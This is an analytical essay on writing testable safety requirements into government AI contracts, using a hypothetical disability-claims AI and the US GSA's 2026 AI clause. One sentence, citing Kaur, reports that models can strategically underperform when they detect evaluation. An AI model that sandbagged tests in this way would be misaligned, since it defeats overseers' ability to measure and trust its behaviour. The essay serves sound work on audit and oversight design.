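A harmful system can have poor safety requirements that are no worse than its other requirements. Robodebt also failed by its own standards. The Royal Commission described the online component as an abject failure, and DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. The package containing the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but it became clear that it never would.

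The difference was in how officials treated the two aims beforehand. They put the expected savings in the budget and designed the letters, website and staffing to achieve them. When the legal requirement threatened the savings, they removed it from the proposal. Leaving out averaging made the proposal easier to approve, but an official who wanted to drop the savings target would have had to explain this to ministers.

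Safety requirements may also fare worse after launch, because the organisation running the system is affected by other failures sooner. The whole country could see HealthCare.gov's breakdown, and the government largely repaired it within about two months. The Royal Commission considered that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, but the government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years. VA postponed further installations of its health record until 2023, and Fierce Healthcare reported that the reason was outages, which all staff could see. By then, the department had known about the invisible queue for a year.

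Phoenix does not fit this pattern. Its victims were the government's own employees, who could see at once that their pay was wrong and had unions to complain for them. They still waited years for a dependable system. Officials may be more likely to admit a problem when it is visible, but it may be no easier to fix.

These cases are all notorious failures, so they cannot show whether safety and accountability requirements fare worse than others. A fair test would compare different requirements for the same systems, whether those systems later succeeded or failed.

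The English health service would be a good place to test this. Researchers could ask the same 178 organisations whether each tool also had a data-protection assessment, a security check and an approved budget. If nearly every tool had a budget and most had a security check, but only 17 per cent had full safety assurance, that would be strong evidence that organisations neglect safety in particular. If the other checks were missing just as often, the problem would be how the health service manages software generally.

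## Whether AI safety can be written as a testable requirement

England's health standards set out what organisations must do before a digital tool reaches patients, but buyers of AI may not know how to write a safety requirement so that a test can show whether a system meets it. Federal officials told GAO that they had trouble deciding how to test AI. Better purchasing will not help if nobody can write such requirements.

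An agency can write a testable requirement for a harm it can name and count. But the test may need thousands of cases, and the agency has to repeat it whenever the model changes.

A benefits office might want an AI system to read disability claims and recommend which ones to refuse, with an official making each final decision. If the first draft of the contract requires only that the system "must be safe and fair", almost any system could pass an acceptance test based on those words.

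### Why older methods strain

If a conventional benefits system refuses someone wrongly, a programmer can find the faulty line of code and correct it. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, such as past claims and the decisions on them, so there is no line about claimants whose illness comes and goes for a programmer to correct. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes such a model as a "learned specification", which can misbehave even when its code is correct.

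When an AI system fails a test, the failure does not point to a line of code that somebody can fix. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) argues that an AI system will always make some mistakes, so a single failure does not prove it defective. Testers have to measure how often it goes wrong in the setting where people will use it.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies Zave and Jackson's formula to machine learning, where training produces much of the specification and many of the domain assumptions are unwritten. The benefits office, for instance, would assume that next year's claimants resemble those in the training data. Bennaceur and her colleagues expect failures and use them to find missing requirements. In a simulated automatic braking system, they found cases where the car did not brake properly for small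 children, for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.

Developers can respond to such a failure by changing the system, making the requirement more precise, or restricting when the system may be used. If the disability AI misreads handwritten medical letters, the supplier could retrain it, or the office could send claims that include them straight to an official.

A language model's output can also vary even when its input stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming tasks to several versions of Claude and repeated each task three to five times. On some tasks, a model's answer passed every check in one run and failed in another. The office therefore cannot assume that an AI that handled a claim correctly once will handle the same claim correctly again.

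The inputs are also open-ended, because claims arrive as forms, doctors' letters and claimants' own accounts, and nobody can list every combination. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which trivial changes to a prompt's formatting made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Two claimants with the same condition could similarly get different recommendations because their doctors formatted their letters differently.

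Researchers noticed these difficulties before language models became common. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) summarises an earlier interview study by Vogelsang and Borg, which found that requirements for machine learning must also cover the training data, the data a system receives in use, and the model's behaviour. A review by Villamizar and others found that older techniques worked poorly for machine learning and that researchers had barely evaluated the proposed replacements. Developers of systems built on language models increasingly write requirements as tests they can run, with cases that have known answers, rules for scoring, and a threshold for passing.

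### Turning "safe and fair" into something to test

Someone has to choose the threshold for acceptable risk, and Levy and Perl find that no major AI framework sets a numerical one. They propose that a public authority first set the maximum failure rate and the conditions of use, and that engineers then test whether a system stays within that rate under those conditions. They borrow the idea from aviation, where a function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation.

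With invented figures, the office's contract and operating rules might contain these terms:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The office follows the AI's recommendation and refuses a claimant who qualifies |
| Maximum rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 qualifying claimants, both overall and in each listed group |
| Test population | A random sample of last year's qualifying claimants; a panel that has not seen the AI's output decides who qualified |
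| Human review | Before any refusal, an official with the power to overrule the AI reads the whole file and writes reasons |
| Log | The system records the model version, the evidence, the recommendation, the official's name, the time spent, the decision and the reasons |
| Suspension trigger | The office stops using the AI if audits find three wrongful refusals among 1,000 qualifying claimants, or if the model changes and nobody has retested it |

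An AI that approved everyone would meet the limit on wrongful refusals. The office therefore also needs a functional requirement, such as recommending refusal for at least 80 per cent of claimants who don't qualify. The supplier then has to meet both requirements with the same model.

The limit for each group covers part of what "fair" means. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses only people with one condition, who make up 5 per cent of qualifying claimants. It could refuse almost 1 in 50 of them and still meet the overall limit of 1 in 1,000. Wiesbrock gives a similar example, in which a system for detecting people on railway tracks roughly meets its average target while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin.

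### How many cases the test needs

To keep the calculation simple, suppose that officials always follow the AI, so every wrong recommendation to refuse becomes a wrongful refusal. If the AI's true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, each qualifying claimant has a 99.9 per cent chance of the right result. The chance that n independent cases all go right is 0.999ⁿ. The office wants this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

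0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

An AI with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would have at most a 5 per cent chance of handling 2,995 cases without an error. If the AI does so, the office can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

The office could instead allow one error. It then has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none:

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

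A test that allows one error takes about 4,740 cases. The office has to choose between this test and one that allows no errors before it starts. If it planned for no errors, found one, and then added cases until it reached 4,740, an unacceptable system would have two chances to pass.

Testing the requirement for a particular group takes a much larger random sample. If the group makes up 5 per cent of qualifying claimants, the office has to draw about 59,900 cases, on average, to get 2,995 from that group. To be 95 per cent sure of getting that many, it would need to draw about 61,700. The office can avoid most of this work by sampling directly from the group, but only if its records show who is in the group.

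The zero-error test can also fail good systems. An AI that wrongly refuses 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22 per cent chance of passing, and a supplier could reasonably object to losing a contract that way. Under a standard formula that Wiesbrock gives, the office would need about 31,500 cases to reduce to 5 per cent both the chance of failing that AI and the chance of passing one that wrongly refuses at the permitted rate.

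The AI can process these cases quickly, but people have to work out the right answers. If the panel spends two hours of staff time on each claim, a test of 2,995 claims would take about 6,000 hours, or three to four years of one person's work. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) identifies this kind of labelling as a major bottleneck and reports that audits often use only 10 to 50 cases. If the disability AI made no errors in 50 cases, the office could be confident only that its error rate was below about 6 per cent, which is 60 times the limit.

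Tests can settle questions about common harms much more easily than questions about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests with no harmful result are enough to support a claim that the harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. But for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 such tests would be weak evidence that an AI had halved the risk. Kaur works in the research laboratory of a company that sells security testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic. A buyer worried about a rare catastrophe, such as targeting software mistaking a school for a military building, would also need other evidence, like an analysis of how the error could happen and what would stop it.

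### What the calculation assumes

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that statistical safety claims are sensitive to biased data and to the assumptions that cases are independent and conditions are stable. Cases are not fully independent if, for example, one clinic writes hundreds of medical letters from the same template. An AI will get all of the letters right or all of them wrong depending on whether it reads the template correctly, so hundreds of successes would really amount to one test.

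The sample also has to match the people who will claim benefits. Wiesbrock imagines two testers checking a system that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One uses mostly pictures of cats and reports 94 per cent accuracy, while the other uses mostly dogs and reports 86 per cent. Both measured correctly, but with the mix of cats and dogs found in Germany, the figure would be 90.7 per cent. In the benefits office, a sample with too many well-documented injuries and too few mental illnesses could make the AI look safer than it is.

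The panel's mistakes could also distort the test. If 1 in 100 of the people it classes as qualifying do not, a perfect AI would appear to make ten errors per 1,000, ten times the limit. The office would therefore have to re-examine every apparent error. Using past decisions as the right answers would be worse, because wrongful refusals that were never appealed would count as correct.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a supplier submits ten versions, all exactly at the limit, and the office tests each on fresh cases, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The office may also be tempted to check results as they arrive and stop when they look good, but the simple calculation is not valid if it does.

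The office's requirement limits only the hazard that somebody thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that puts an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The method stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop.

Li and colleagues' method builds on a 1953 technique that biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. In the simplest version, the tester divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of cases. If an office tests 3,000 claims and sees six types of failure once each, the estimated chance that the next claim will reveal a new type is 6 in 3,000, or 1 in 500. Li and colleagues tried their method on records of AI coding agents. In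 its basic form, it requires cases drawn independently from real use, and someone still has to decide what counts as a new type of failure.

*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", for when the range of plausible success rates includes the pass mark. If the office has tested only 2,000 claims, the result is inconclusive even if it found no errors. The contract should state who pays for more testing after an inconclusive result and whether the office may use the system in the meantime.

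All these calculations also assume that a model behaves in use as it did in testing, but Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform when they detect that they are being evaluated.

### What an update does to the results

The 2,995 clean cases are evidence about one version of the model, with one set of instructions and settings. The office can apply them to a new version only if it assumes the two behave alike, and recent experiments give little reason to assume that.

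*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well language models grade the relevance of passages to search queries. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini with the same instructions, 28 per cent of grades went from right to wrong, compared with 2.3 per cent when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash. The instructions also mattered, as the same GPT update increased overall accuracy when they were more structured.

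Even 2.3 per cent is 23 times the office's limit, although the comparison is loose. The graders used a four-point scale, and the models matched human graders only about half the time to begin with, whereas a disability AI would have to start from a far higher standard. But the experiment shows that a newer model can get answers wrong that an older model in the same product family got right.

An update can raise a model's average score and still cause such losses. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates to small open models that improved average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. Each update also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence in the new answer, but no single sign worked across all tasks and updates. The office therefore cannot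 safely retest only the claims that look risky.

An AI system's compliance with a requirement is less stable if nobody wrote the requirement down. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 60 requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. In 41 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. But when the model changed, compliance with unstated requirements was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20 per cent as compliance with stated ones.

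Suppose the disability AI always points out missing medical evidence during the office's trial, so nobody writes this down as a requirement. The next version may stop doing it, and the office would have no test to detect the change.

Putting every requirement into the model's instructions is not a good solution either, because Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19 per cent as they added more requirements. This gives some support to Pahlka's warning about long lists, but the office can test for a requirement without including it in the instructions. For example, it could keep the instructions short and still check, at every update, that the AI mentions missing evidence.

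Hosted models can also change without a new name or version number. Chishti and colleagues cite research by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. In their own trial, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but its answer the next day failed one test. They suspected an unannounced change, though with so few runs the difference could have been ordinary variation. The contract determines whether a supplier must give notice of changes.

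The office may not know about a change, so it needs the suspension trigger as well as the test before launch. The trigger in the table would suspend the system after three wrongful refusals in a batch of 1,000 audited claimants. An AI at exactly the permitted rate would trip it by chance in about 8 per cent of batches, and one at five times that rate would trip it in about 88 per cent. A trigger of one error would catch problems sooner, but it would suspend an AI at the permitted rate in most batches.

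The contract or operating rules should also name the official who can stop the system when the trigger is met, and explain how staff will process claims meanwhile and which past refusals they will reopen. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes giving representatives of affected communities a right to pause particular functions, and turning their complaints into tests that developers rerun on each release. Mushkani derived the scheme from the documents of four urban planning projects and has not shown that it works in a benefits office.

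### From principles to contract clauses

An error rate does not measure whether a claimant can understand a refusal or whether an official can overrule the AI. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to put both into a contract. The buyer turns an ethical principle into a requirement about how people and the system interact, then writes a clause, which can set a minimum for every bidder, a criterion for comparing bids, or a condition for accepting the finished system.

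For example, the principle of transparency could become a requirement that officials can understand why the AI recommended refusing a claim. The contract could require the supplier to demonstrate this in an acceptance test in which officials work through realistic claims.

Abbasi and colleagues sort the requirements under five headings. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the disability office.

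| Heading | What the buyer specifies | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | What the system must explain, to whom and when | Each recommendation to refuse identifies the legal condition and the evidence behind it |
| Human oversight and control | Where people must confirm a result, and how they can override or stop the system | No refusal takes effect until an official approves it |
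| User competence and cognitive load | Training, clear warnings and limits on mental effort | Officials complete a set of practice claims before using the AI |
| Accountability and traceability | Which records the system keeps and who can inspect them | An appeal tribunal can see the original recommendation and the model version |
| Adaptivity and behavioural predictability | How the system may change and who approves it | The office retests and approves each new version |

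The scheme would help officials notice topics they might otherwise leave to the supplier. But Abbasi and colleagues built it from existing research and have not tested it in practice, so nobody yet knows whether buyers who use it write better contracts or wrongly refuse fewer people.

The sample clause also shows that a requirement can be easy to test but too weak. It would require a public case-handling system to let a person override every AI recommendation, and to log the recommendation and the final decision. A tester could confirm this in minutes by pressing the override button and opening the log, but the system would pass even if officials never had time to override a recommendation.

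### What "a human decides" leaves out

Abbasi and colleagues warn that time pressure or a poor interface can make human control unusable even when it is present. The federal personnel agency makes a related distinction between officials who independently review the record and those who merely ratify an AI's output. Either kind of official would satisfy a contract that requires only that "a human decides".

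Suppose an official needs 40 minutes to read a disability file but has to decide 40 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. She has about 11 minutes for each claim, so she cannot review them all properly, however well the supplier designed the screen. The office could set a maximum daily caseload, but a contract with the supplier would not be enough to ensure this, because the duty falls on the office.

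An official who sees only "refuse, 93 per cent confidence" has little basis for disagreeing with the AI. She needs the full file, the evidence the AI relied on and a list of documents it could not read. The office could also have her record a provisional view before she sees the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation does not shape her first reading.

The office needs to know how often officials overrule the AI and whether they are right to do so. A low override rate could mean that the AI is accurate or that officials approve everything. To find out which, the office could plant claims with deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many of the errors officials catch. Staff would remove the planted claims before any letter went out.

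The results would show how much protection human review provides. If the AI wrongly recommends refusing 1 in 200 qualifying claimants and officials catch 80 per cent of those errors, the office wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000. If officials catch only 40 per cent, it wrongly refuses 3 in 1,000 and breaches its limit, even though the AI has not changed.

Measuring the two parts separately can also reduce the amount of testing needed. The office would need 598 cases without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the AI's own error rate was below 1 in 200. If officials then caught all 14 planted errors, the office could be 95 per cent confident that they catch more than 80 per cent. Either conclusion could be wrong, so the office's confidence in the combined result is at least 90 per cent.

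This shortcut works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Officials may take more care when they know about the exercise, and they may check less as they come to trust the system. The office would need to keep planting errors after launch and mix them into ordinary work.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) proposes letting a model's outputs vary as long as only checked results take effect. If the office replaced the official with a second AI, the check would itself be uncertain. The office would then have to measure how often both models make the same mistake, which could happen often if they were trained on similar data.

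### Why AI can be easier to test than payroll

In some ways, the benefits office is better placed to run tests than the team behind Phoenix was. A realistic test of Phoenix would have involved managers entering late paperwork and advisers applying thousands of pay rules. The office can run 2,995 old disability claims through a model overnight without affecting anyone's payment. It can use the same claims to compare several suppliers.

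Retesting after the model changes costs even less, because the office can reuse the right answers from the panel's 6,000 hours of work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tests that runs automatically after any change to the model, its instructions or the documents it uses. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to stay on a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, so that they control when updates happen. Under Chishti and colleagues' proposal, the buyer sets its own threshold for each type of risk, and an update that misses any of them must be reviewed before it goes into service.

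The office can also run experiments on an AI that would be difficult with human officials, who might remember a claim they had already seen. It could submit the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's name or first language, and count how often the recommendation changes. It would also have to resubmit unchanged claims to see how much the output varies anyway. This test needs no panel, because these details should make no difference whether or not the claimant qualifies.

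Automated checking could reduce the panel's work further. Li and colleagues extend their method so that a cheap AI judge can do some of the sorting while people check a portion of the cases, and the statistical guarantee still holds. That could let offices that now manage only 50 cases afford large tests.

Unlike payroll calculations, the panel's answers depend on judgement. They can also become outdated when the law changes or a new illness appears. Reused test cases lose their value if the supplier trains the model on them or adjusts it until it passes. The office would need to keep the cases secret and regularly replace some.

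The same claims can also show how often officials make mistakes without AI. If officials wrongly refuse 1 in 50 qualifying claimants, an AI-assisted process that wrongly refuses 1 in 500 would exceed the office's limit of 1 in 1,000 but harm far fewer people. The office would then have to decide whether to keep that limit and continue with the more harmful process in the meantime.

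## Whether standard clauses and binding rules fill the gap

The disability office in the last example had to choose an error limit, work out a sample size and decide when to suspend its AI. Few agencies have staff who can do all of this. A central body could save them some of this work by writing a standard clause for use in many contracts. A government can also set binding rules on what its agencies must check before they use AI.

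In 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a standard clause, 552.239-7001, that gives agencies useful terms on data, testing and changes to a model. The clause does not limit how often a system may harm someone, so an agency that needs such a limit still has to write its own.

### Three versions of the federal clause

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026 with a planned update to its Multiple Award Schedule, the pre-negotiated contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), GSA was following M-25-22, the White House budget office's memo on buying AI. GSA gave companies two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline when they asked for more time. Burr & Forman called the draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' obligations when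 they use AI in federal work.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have licensed the government to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the AI from refusing a task on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA published the draft about a week after the Defense Department cut off Anthropic over similar wording. Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A supplier could have complied by removing a filter, but it was unclear what the draft required for a refusal the model had learned.

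The licence would have made agencies' own requirements more important. Suppose a supplier's policy forbids customers to refuse benefits without human review. Under the March draft, the supplier could not have made its system decline the work on that ground. Claimants would have kept the protection only if the agency had put it in the order.

GSA withdrew the licence in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the new draft limited the government to the purposes defined in each contract or order. It also dropped the ban on refusals. GSA took comments on this version until 3 August through its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

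GSA issued the final clause at the end of September in memo RGO-2026-01. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes that followed more than 75 comments over the summer.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | Large language models that process government data, except those built into common products or incidental to the contract | Language models that the government buys, including document and productivity tools |
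| Factual accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | A plain duty to ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's share of the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25 per cent of the affected order |

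The change in the first row matters most to people outside the contract. A model that scores benefit claims for possible fraud is AI, but usually not a language model. The March draft covered such a model, but the final clause covers it only if a language model is a material feature of the product.

In another respect, the final clause is wider than the June draft because it covers common office products with built-in AI, which GSA had proposed to exclude. The clause does not apply, however, if the government neither requires nor uses the language model and the model processes no government data. GSA's own building-maintenance software, which came with a chatbot the agency had not requested, could therefore fall under the clause once staff started using the chatbot, if the contract contained the clause and the chatbot counted as a material feature.

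The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which is an agency's approved departure from its published purchasing regulation. GSA's purchasing staff must follow the text of such deviations in place of the codified regulation, according to an April edition of the memo from GSA (2026). Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts. GSA can rescind the clause without formal rulemaking. The agency has promised a rulemaking with another round of public comment but has set no dates.

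GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in a 6 November update, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA buys on behalf of much of the government, so the clause could reach many agencies. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that GSA intended the June draft for its government-wide contracts. But an agency that writes its own contract does not have to use the clause. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* suggests that the clause could eventually become part of the purchasing rules for the whole government and for defence.

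### Deadlines and promises of effort

An official can check whether a supplier met a deadline, but showing that the supplier's efforts were not reasonable is much harder, especially when the supplier holds most of the evidence. The final clause contains both kinds of duty. Some of the details below come from *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends parts of the clause to private companies.

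| What the supplier must do | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|
| Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Deadline |
| Report a material change that weakens guardrails, performance or truthfulness within seven days of identifying it | Deadline, but the supplier first has to notice the change and consider it material |
| Pass on an outside developer's notice that it is retiring a model within five business days | Deadline |
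| Delete government data when the contract ends, and document the deletion | Checkable result |
| Give access to a new model for 30 days before replacing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version | Reasonable efforts |
| Provide tools for the government's automated tests | Best efforts |
| Choose and oversee subcontractors carefully | Best efforts |
| Design the model to answer factual questions accurately | Reasonable efforts |

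The firm duties concern reporting and data, while the only duty about the quality of the answers is to make reasonable efforts. This accuracy requirement is under-specified because two suppliers could both meet it even if one's model wrongly recommended refusing 1 in 50 qualifying claimants and the other's 1 in 5,000.

The June wording was stricter but not better, because no supplier can "ensure" that a language model always answers truthfully. The government could therefore have found any supplier in breach whenever it wanted to. A contract can avoid both problems by setting a maximum error rate for a particular task, as in the disability office's requirement.

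The final wording contains one possible exception. After the promise of reasonable efforts, it adds that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A lawyer could read this as a separate, absolute duty. An agency could test it by asking the model questions that have no settled answer, but it would still have to decide how many overconfident answers were too many.

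The seven-day notice deals with unannounced changes, but the seven days begin only when the supplier identifies the change. If the supplier identifies a change three weeks after it happens and then uses the full seven days, an office that decides 200 claims each working day will have decided 4,000 claims before it hears about the change.

The supplier may also never detect a change's harmful effects on disability claims, because it tests its models only on general tasks. If it saw only a better average score, it would have nothing to report. The supplier's notice can therefore prompt an extra audit, but it cannot replace the office's own audits. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any harmful effects the supplier found.

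The 30-day trial of a new model could be more useful to an office that already has test cases with agreed answers. Zava argues that an evaluation window is of little use to an office without its own test suite. Without one, the disability office would have to do its panel's 6,000 hours of work in about 22 working days, which would take more than 35 full-time staff.

Some suppliers already give more notice than this. Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire one of its models on 30 November, 61 days later. But many agencies buy AI from a company that resells or builds on another developer's model. If that developer controls when the model is retired, the agency's supplier has to pass on the notice and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available. The agency could then have much less than 30 days to test the replacement.

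### The right to test and suspend

Under the final clause, the government may run its own automated tests of bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. It can test the system with the same settings and connected documents its staff use, so the results are more relevant than those from a supplier's demonstration.

This right would have helped the Federal Emergency Management Agency test its planning tool after awarding the contract. It would also help officials whose vendors refuse to share accuracy figures, because the officials could produce their own. It is probably the part of the clause that best addresses the problems GAO found.

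But the clause does not require an agency to run any tests. An agency also needs test cases, correct answers and a pass mark. A central office could help by sharing tests for common tasks, such as answering questions about benefits, but a general test would not show how often a model misreads medical evidence.

The government can now suspend use at any time. Under the earlier drafts, it could suspend use until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, which left room for dispute about whether a problem existed. The disability office could therefore follow its own rule of stopping after three wrongful refusals without first proving that the supplier had broken the contract.

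A supplier must also provide a summary of the recorded steps between a question and an answer, including the sources the system retrieved and any human reviewers who had access. Officials or auditors could use this summary to reconstruct part of a decision, but it covers only steps the system performs and records. If a required function does not exist when the contract is awarded, the supplier may offer an interim substitute while it tries to build that function. GSA acknowledges that the summary is not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

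The summary alone does not meet an accountability requirement. The office must still record its official's reasons and tell the claimant how to appeal, and a supplier cannot do either on its behalf.

### Why the clause has more on data than on harm

The March draft had nine pages. Its data rules covered who owned the data, what suppliers could do with it, where they could keep it, how they had to separate it from other customers' data, when employees could view it and how to delete it. Suppliers would have had to provide exports in formats such as JSON or XML, complete enough for the government to rebuild its records in another system. After a security incident, they would have had to send daily updates and keep their logs for at least 90 days.

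The word "safety" appeared twice in the draft, once in the notice about weakened guardrails and once in the list of things the government might test. The draft protected people's personal information, but it set no limit on wrong decisions about them and gave them no way to appeal.

GSA kept refining the data terms. The final clause protects "government usage context", defined as records that are created by the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works. Records that are harmless individually can count if together they support a conclusion about the government's private activities. The definition resembles a three-part test that Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticised regulation by contract, proposed at a GSA hearing in July. There is no comparable definition of a harmful error.

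The imbalance fits the argument that a requirement survives when someone with authority defends it. The government has reason to negotiate every definition to protect its information, and suppliers have reason to do the same to protect their products, but claimants are not party to the contract.

There is also a more charitable explanation. GSA titled the June draft "Basic Safeguarding of Data", so readers should not expect a complete set of safety requirements. Data duties are much the same in every office, because an agency wants a supplier to delete its files whether it uses the model to summarise meetings or assess disabilities. But harms depend on the use, and a limit on wrongful refusals would be irrelevant in a contract for meeting notes.

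A standard clause could deal with this by leaving blanks. For high-impact uses, it could require the contracting officer to enter the harm, its maximum rate, the test and the point at which use must stop, and treat the contract as incomplete until every blank was filled. GSA could write the clause without knowing anything about disability benefits. A hurried official might enter something meaningless, as Pahlka's argument about long lists would predict, but a reviewer can spot an empty or silly entry more easily than a missing clause.

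### Suppliers' objections and GSA's replies

Suppliers objected most to duties they said they could not carry out. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, wanted GSA's rules on unbiased AI to require only commercially reasonable efforts, and wanted GSA to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility for how a model behaves. Those rules came from a 2025 executive order against "woke AI", and the June draft required contractors to ensure that their models did not favour an "ideological dogma".

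GSA largely gave way. It removed the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgements, and required only reasonable efforts on factual answers. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman welcomed the change and said the revisions reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. Contractors must still supply documents about the principles when asked, and the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content".

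Nobody has defined that phrase. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it could mean very different things to different people, and wanted requirements that contractors and the educated public could understand. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final clause was a clear improvement but said an official could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor. They have some reason to worry, because the test is undefined and is combined with a power to suspend at any time.

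A second dispute concerned companies further down the supply chain. In March GSA proposed to make the contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, whether or not that company had signed anything. Pullin and colleagues point out that some of these companies may not know they are supporting a federal contract. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, said the June version's duties on developers of open-weight models were unworkable. These developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so they may have no relationship with the contractor.

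Nvidia, the chipmaker, argued that duties should depend on who handles the data rather than who made the model. GSA adopted much of this approach. The duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the rules on foreign control do not have to be passed on for models whose weights, training data and code are all public. This exception does not cover models for which only the weights are public.

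This change is reasonable for protecting data but less suitable for safety. A developer that never sees a government file can still release a model that makes mistakes about disability claims. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause but may be unable to correct another company's model. An agency in this position needs a test of the whole service and the right to stop using it.

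Suppliers also worried about cost. The June draft gave them a chance to correct a breach before the government terminated a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause set the cap on removal costs at 25 per cent of the order. PSC had asked for a phased introduction, but GSA let contracting officers use the clause at once and made it mandatory about three weeks later.

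Some companies remain unhappy with the clause. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the June draft, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said in October that parts of the final clause could still keep companies out of the government market. If many good suppliers stayed away, agencies would have less choice and less bargaining power over safety. Nobody can tell yet whether this will happen, because the clause has been mandatory for less than two months.

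### Small purchases and particular hazards

A standard clause protects an agency only if the agency buys through a contract that contains it. An order under a GSA contract can include the clause, however small the order. But the clause does not cover the cheap or free tools that employees sign up for online. Federal rules exempt most purchases of up to $15,000 from nearly all standard clauses.

When the clause does apply, it generally overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, which protects an office whose staff click "I agree" without reading the terms. Without the March licence, though, the override has less effect on the restrictions in a supplier's usage policy, because it only applies to those that conflict with something in the clause.

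The limit on removal costs gives agencies little protection on small orders. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic gives agencies a 40 per cent discount on usage charges with no minimum purchase. If an agency placed a $2,000 order that carried the clause and later terminated it for cause, the supplier would owe at most $500 towards removing the model, even if the agency had spent months building its casework system around it.

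The clause may help some cities. Federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through GSA's schedule, and the March draft defined "government" to include any body entitled to buy through GSA. A city that reused one of GSA's contracts could get data protection and testing rights it could not have negotiated on its own.

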